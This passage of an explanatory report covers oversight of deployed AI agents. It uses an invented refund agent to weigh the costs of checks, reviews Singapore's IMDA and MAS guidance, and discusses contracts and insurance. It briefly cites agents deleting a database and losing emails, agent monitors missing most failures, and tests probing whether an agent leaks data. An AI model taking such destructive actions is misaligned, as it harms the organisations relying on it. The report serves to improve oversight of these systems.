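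The size of each fault hardly affects the case for extra checks, because a fault twice as large costs twice as much per day but reviewers find it in about half the time. The reviewers' catch rate matters more. If they notice only 30% of the errors in the sample instead of 60%, each fault runs nearly twice as long, and doubling the checks saves about €74,900 a year. A retailer with poor reviewers therefore has a stronger duty to check more cases or to give its reviewers a better screen, which may be cheaper.

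The software's advantage depends on the assumption that it finds every fault. But software that compares payments with rules will not detect that the agent has paid the wrong Anna Novak. If it finds only three of the six faults, it still prevents €35,200 of losses. The extra checks would prevent €18,700 of losses from the other three but cost €38,900, so the Hand formula would not require them, and it is arguable whether the British standard would.

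An organisation can also make its duty look smaller by not looking for faults. A retailer that does no sampling may count one fault a year where a retailer that samples would count six, and so appear to need neither control. A court can guard against this by putting the burden of proof on the organisation, as the 1974 Act does, or by rejecting a low fault count from an organisation that had no means of finding faults.

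### What Singapore asks of deployers

Most deployers will start from an official list rather than calculate any of this from scratch. One of the most detailed is the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after receiving feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's reach before they deploy it, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the system, and tell users what it can do. It prefers limits enforced by software to instructions the agent may ignore. Removing a tool, for instance, is safer than telling the agent not to use it. The deleted Replit database and the lost emails at Meta support that preference.

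Some of IMDA's other recommendations are less obvious:

- Every agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department.
- Employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.
- When the approval system fails or a supervisor is unreachable, the agent should not act.
- Changes such as a new model or tool should trigger a review before they take effect.
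- Nobody should be able to delete the records of failed runs.

The rule about unreachable supervisors suits refunds, where a customer can wait until morning. Applying it to an agent that orders urgent medicine would be dangerous, because doing nothing can also cause harm. An organisation should decide for each action whether blocking it or letting it proceed is safer when no supervisor can be reached.

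IMDA illustrates its advice with cases that companies supplied. Dayos, which sells business software, scored every type of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits some of the automated cases.

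The sorting is sensible, but Dayos treats everything in the automated group as fully reversible. If the agent gives access to the wrong person, staff can withdraw it later, but they cannot retrieve what that person copied in the meantime, which could be up to two weeks. Dayos relies on the user's confirmation for these requests, but an impostor would confirm too. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so the case shows that a company can organise work this way but does not show how well the arrangement catches mistakes.

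GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released programming agents in stages. It first gave them only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a controlled route for connecting such tools. It also found that approval requests were tiring people, and let users run some commands in restricted environments without asking each time.

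Singapore may soon ask organisations to adopt more controls. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported on 6 October that the government was considering stricter measures as systems become more autonomous. Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) reported that existing guidelines apply in the meantime. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported a month later that the government was still working on safeguards and standards with industry and other regulators.

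### What a financial regulator expects

Banks in Singapore face firmer expectations. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk that cover AI agents and apply to every financial institution, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect a year later. Controls over a system's life cycle take effect in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore published AI risk management operationalisation handbook*.

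MAS guidelines are not law, and an institution that departs from them commits no offence. But MAS considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk, so each institution has a strong reason to follow them.

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft expected boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks themselves. It also allowed institutions to apply the guidelines in proportion to their size, AI use and risks, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A bank that uses an agent to summarise meetings should not need the same controls as one whose agent moves money.

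For agents that act on their own, MAS and industry partners published a separate proposal in July, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that checkpoints in the workflow verify and record each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out, to keep it within a defined mandate and risk limits. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* adds that the proposal defines how human oversight is triggered. Companies have tried it for payments, among other uses. Fintech News Singapore describes it as a potential approach, so MAS does not yet require it.

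A mandate check of this kind would have stopped several of the accidents described earlier, such as the 85% discount on a flagship device. It would not have stopped the refund to the wrong Anna Novak, because any reasonable mandate for the refund agent would allow a €150 payment to a customer with a recent order.

### Authority, and the limits of one organisation's control

Passi and Singh add demands that concern people more than software. They want deployers to decide beforehand what counts as an incident, how staff report one, and who can insist on an independent review. They count a good result reached by a bad method as an incident, so the retailer would have to investigate a refund agent that never checks delivery records, even if every payment so far had been correct.

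Passi and Singh also want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order work to be redone, and to give those people time to do this. Without that time, oversight becomes an informal extra duty for someone who already has a full workload. They have not tested these recommendations in a trial, but a company can adopt most of them by naming a few people and adjusting some schedules.

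Some risks lie outside any one organisation's control. Reid and colleagues' framework, written for the Australian government, covers agents that interact and distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. The examples from the refund department are invented.

| Setting | Refund example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The refund agent passes cases to the retailer's own fraud agent | The retailer |
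| Several organisations accept common rules | Sellers' agents settle returns on a shared marketplace | The marketplace and the sellers together |
| No central authority | Customers' personal agents file claims from anywhere on the internet | Partly the retailer; otherwise nobody yet, or public bodies |

In the open setting, one person's software could file thousands of plausible claims for broken kettles under different names. The retailer cannot control that software or demand its logs, but it can limit what its own agent pays, ask claimants for proof of purchase, or stop accepting automated claims. It could reasonably be blamed for paying all the claims without a cap, but not for lacking a way to identify every agent on the internet.

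Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations and deliberately leave out failures that involve a single agent, so their framework helps little with most errors in the refund workflow. Its main use is to stop people from demanding controls that an organisation has no power to apply. An organisation can always decide not to deploy an agent in a setting it cannot govern, and Reid and colleagues include this among the choices for deployers.

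### Which demands fit which deployments

Official lists seldom say which items matter most. The following table sorts the main demands by cost and by the evidence described so far.

| Demand | Where it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions that software enforces | Nearly every deployment | Cheap, and several accidents followed where they were missing |
| A way to stop the agent, and a named person who may use it | Nearly every deployment | Limits the harm from faults nobody foresaw |
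| Logs that the agent cannot alter | Nearly every deployment | Repair can cost a hundred times more without them |
| Regular checks on a random sample | Nearly every deployment | Can find faults that nobody suspects |
| A person whom customers can reach | Nearly every deployment | Customers often notice errors first |
| Approval before each decision | High stakes only | Costs more than it saves on a €150 refund |
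| Written reasons from the reviewer | High stakes only | Takes time, but later shows what the reviewer considered |
| Independent outside audit | High stakes only | Expensive, and useful mainly when an organisation has reason to hide faults |
| Override rates and review times as proof of good oversight | Little evidence | A careful and a careless reviewer can have the same figures |
| Agents that monitor other agents, as the main safeguard | Little evidence | The monitor Zhao and colleagues tested missed about 70% of failures or more |
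| Training about automation bias, on its own | Little evidence | Trained physicians still followed wrong advice |

The evidence for the controls that suit nearly every deployment is not especially rigorous. It comes mostly from past accidents and arithmetic, and no randomised trial has compared companies that keep their logs with companies that delete them. These controls belong in the first group because they are cheap enough to justify even if they help only occasionally. How much of each to ask for still depends on the case. For example, an agent that only drafts meeting notes needs a few files sampled each month rather than 40 cases a day.

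High stakes should mean serious or irreversible harm to a person, whatever the amount of money. A wrongly closed account may cost the retailer nothing but leave a market trader without income for a month. IMDA suggests requiring approval for all irreversible actions, including payments and outgoing messages. Applied literally, that would require a person to approve every refund and confirmation email, which would bring back the 22 reviewers. IMDA itself writes that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and elsewhere gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount.

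Controls with little evidence behind them can still be worth trying. A sudden fall in review times is a good reason to look more closely at a team. IMDA presents it as a possible sign of fatigue, not as proof, and review times should not be accepted in place of a test. IMDA also recommends showing reviewers a confidence score, but the trial with physicians tested a rating from separate systems, not a score that the agent gives itself.

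### Who can demand what

A control may be reasonable and still have nobody in a position to insist on it.

| Who | What they can demand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Audit rights, notice of incidents, caps on the agent's actions | Small customers have little bargaining power |
| Regulators | Controls before any harm occurs | Many sectors have no specific rules for agents |
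| Insurers | Evidence of controls, as a condition of cover | They care about harm only if they would have to pay for it |
| People affected by decisions | Review of their own case, and compensation | They learn of a problem last and cannot inspect the system |

Suppose a kettle maker pays the retailer to handle refunds on its behalf. Its contract can require the retailer to keep logs for two years, let an auditor examine a sample of cases, report any systematic fault within three days, and get approval before paying out more than a fixed amount in a day. Each clause needs to be specific. A right to inspect logs is no use if the retailer has already deleted them, and the contract needs to define "incident" to include wrong payments as well as security breaches.

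The retailer needs similar terms from the company that provides its agent. Passi and Singh argue that access to records should not depend on the vendor's goodwill after something has gone wrong. Suppose the provider learns at once that a model update makes agents misapply refund rules, but takes 29 days to tell its customers, as OpenAI did in telling Services Australia about the Medicare portal. The retailer's own sampling would often find the fault sooner, so the fault would last 8.6 days on average. If the provider gave notice after three days instead, the average would fall to 2.7 days and the retailer would save about €8,800, and a clause requiring this would cost almost nothing to write.

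A large provider may refuse to change its standard terms. Small companies have more control over what they connect an agent to than over those terms. IMDA advises organisations to reconsider a deployment when the contract leaves gaps. The retailer could choose another provider or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

Contracts don't protect people who haven't signed them. The Business Times article on liability also warns that a blanket disclaimer saying an agent "may behave unexpectedly" looks weak once the agent's actions have real consequences. A regulator is more useful to people outside the contract because it can act before anyone is hurt.

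Insurers can also ask for controls, and they have been rethinking what they cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Since 2025 the start-up Armilla has offered policies through Lloyd's of London that cover claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. These policies would probably not cover a refund agent that had always made 1% of its payments wrongly, because its performance would not have declined.

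Even without an exclusion, the retailer's policies may not cover a wrong refund. Crime insurance usually covers theft, but nobody stole the €150. Cyber insurance often requires a security breach, but the agent used its normal access. The retailer should ask its insurer in writing whether an authorised agent's mistaken payments are covered, and which controls it must keep running. If cover depends on a daily cap and someone switches the cap off during a busy week, the insurer may refuse to pay.

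The first Anna Novak has the weakest position. She can demand her refund, and in the EU she can ask for the personal data the retailer holds about her, which might include the note "matched by name only". But she can't demand that the retailer compare messages with orders for the next customer. Her complaint leads to that check only if the retailer investigates the cause, or if a regulator or court hears of enough similar cases.

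### Does this burden small organisations?

Many of these controls cost about the same for organisations of any size, so they burden small ones most. Mitchell and colleagues point out that most deployers cannot afford to test an agent's behaviour thoroughly. If regulators required such testing anyway, large companies would comply, while small ones would give up on agents or quietly ignore the rules.

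The objection is a good argument against demanding the same product from everyone. If a small shop handles 100 refund requests a day, a 0.5% fault costs it €75 a day. The €15,000 software would have to shorten such faults by a total of 200 days a year to pay for itself. But if the shop's faults are outdated rules, the owner can spend four minutes a day comparing the agent's rules with the current ones by hand. That costs €970 a year and pays for itself if it shortens those faults by a total of 13 days a year. It is therefore reasonable to ask both businesses for a daily comparison, but only the larger one for the software.

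Small organisations also have cheaper ways to reduce risk. The shop can keep the agent from paying more than €50 without the owner's approval, or let it draft decisions without sending any money. An agent that can do fewer things also needs less testing. Providers can build logs, caps and stop controls into their products so that thousands of customers don't have to build their own.

However, people affected by an agent's errors should not get less protection because the organisation using it is small. A clinic with three employees can harm a patient as badly as a large hospital can. If it cannot afford the controls that make an agent safe for prescriptions, it should not use the agent for prescriptions. The draft MAS guidelines allowed for this by taking account of risk as well as size, which a blanket exemption for organisations below a certain number of employees would fail to do.

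### Does it produce paperwork instead of detection?

An organisation can meet most of these demands on paper. It can appoint an owner who never looks at the agent, write a policy on reviewing errors and give everyone an hour of training. Knight Capital had reviewed its controls and its chief executive had signed a certificate before its 2012 failure. An inspector with little time will also tend to ask for documents, because they are easier to inspect than results.

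The damage is worse when people are judged by a figure they can directly control. If a regulator treated a low override rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, reviewers could most easily raise the rate by reversing a few correct decisions at random, and some customers would lose refunds they were owed.

Organisations can reasonably be asked to demonstrate, wherever possible, that their controls work. IMDA recommends that organisations deploying the personal agent OpenClaw attempt forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold. In another IMDA case, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an agent at a property company would reveal data to staff who were not entitled to it, which an access policy could not have shown. Knovel logged in through seven user accounts, asked indirect questions about parts of the business that those accounts should not reach, and compared the answers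 with those given to authorised staff.

For the refund workflow, a business customer or regulator could ask for similar evidence:

- the share of planted errors that reviewers caught in the last quarter;
- how long the last five faults ran before someone noticed them;
- the date and result of the last attempt to stop the agent and restore its data.

Organisations can manipulate these figures as well. A manager can plant errors that nobody could miss, or leave an embarrassing fault off the list. If an outsider chooses which errors to plant, the manager can't easily rig the test. Hiding a fault is riskier when customers' complaints and bank records may reveal it later.

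Some paperwork helps people detect and repair errors. Recording which refund rule the agent used is purely clerical, but in the earlier example it cut the cost of finding the wrong payments to a hundredth. A training certificate that nobody will consult doesn't help in this way. Before demanding a document, a regulator or customer should be able to say who will read it and what that person could do differently as a result.
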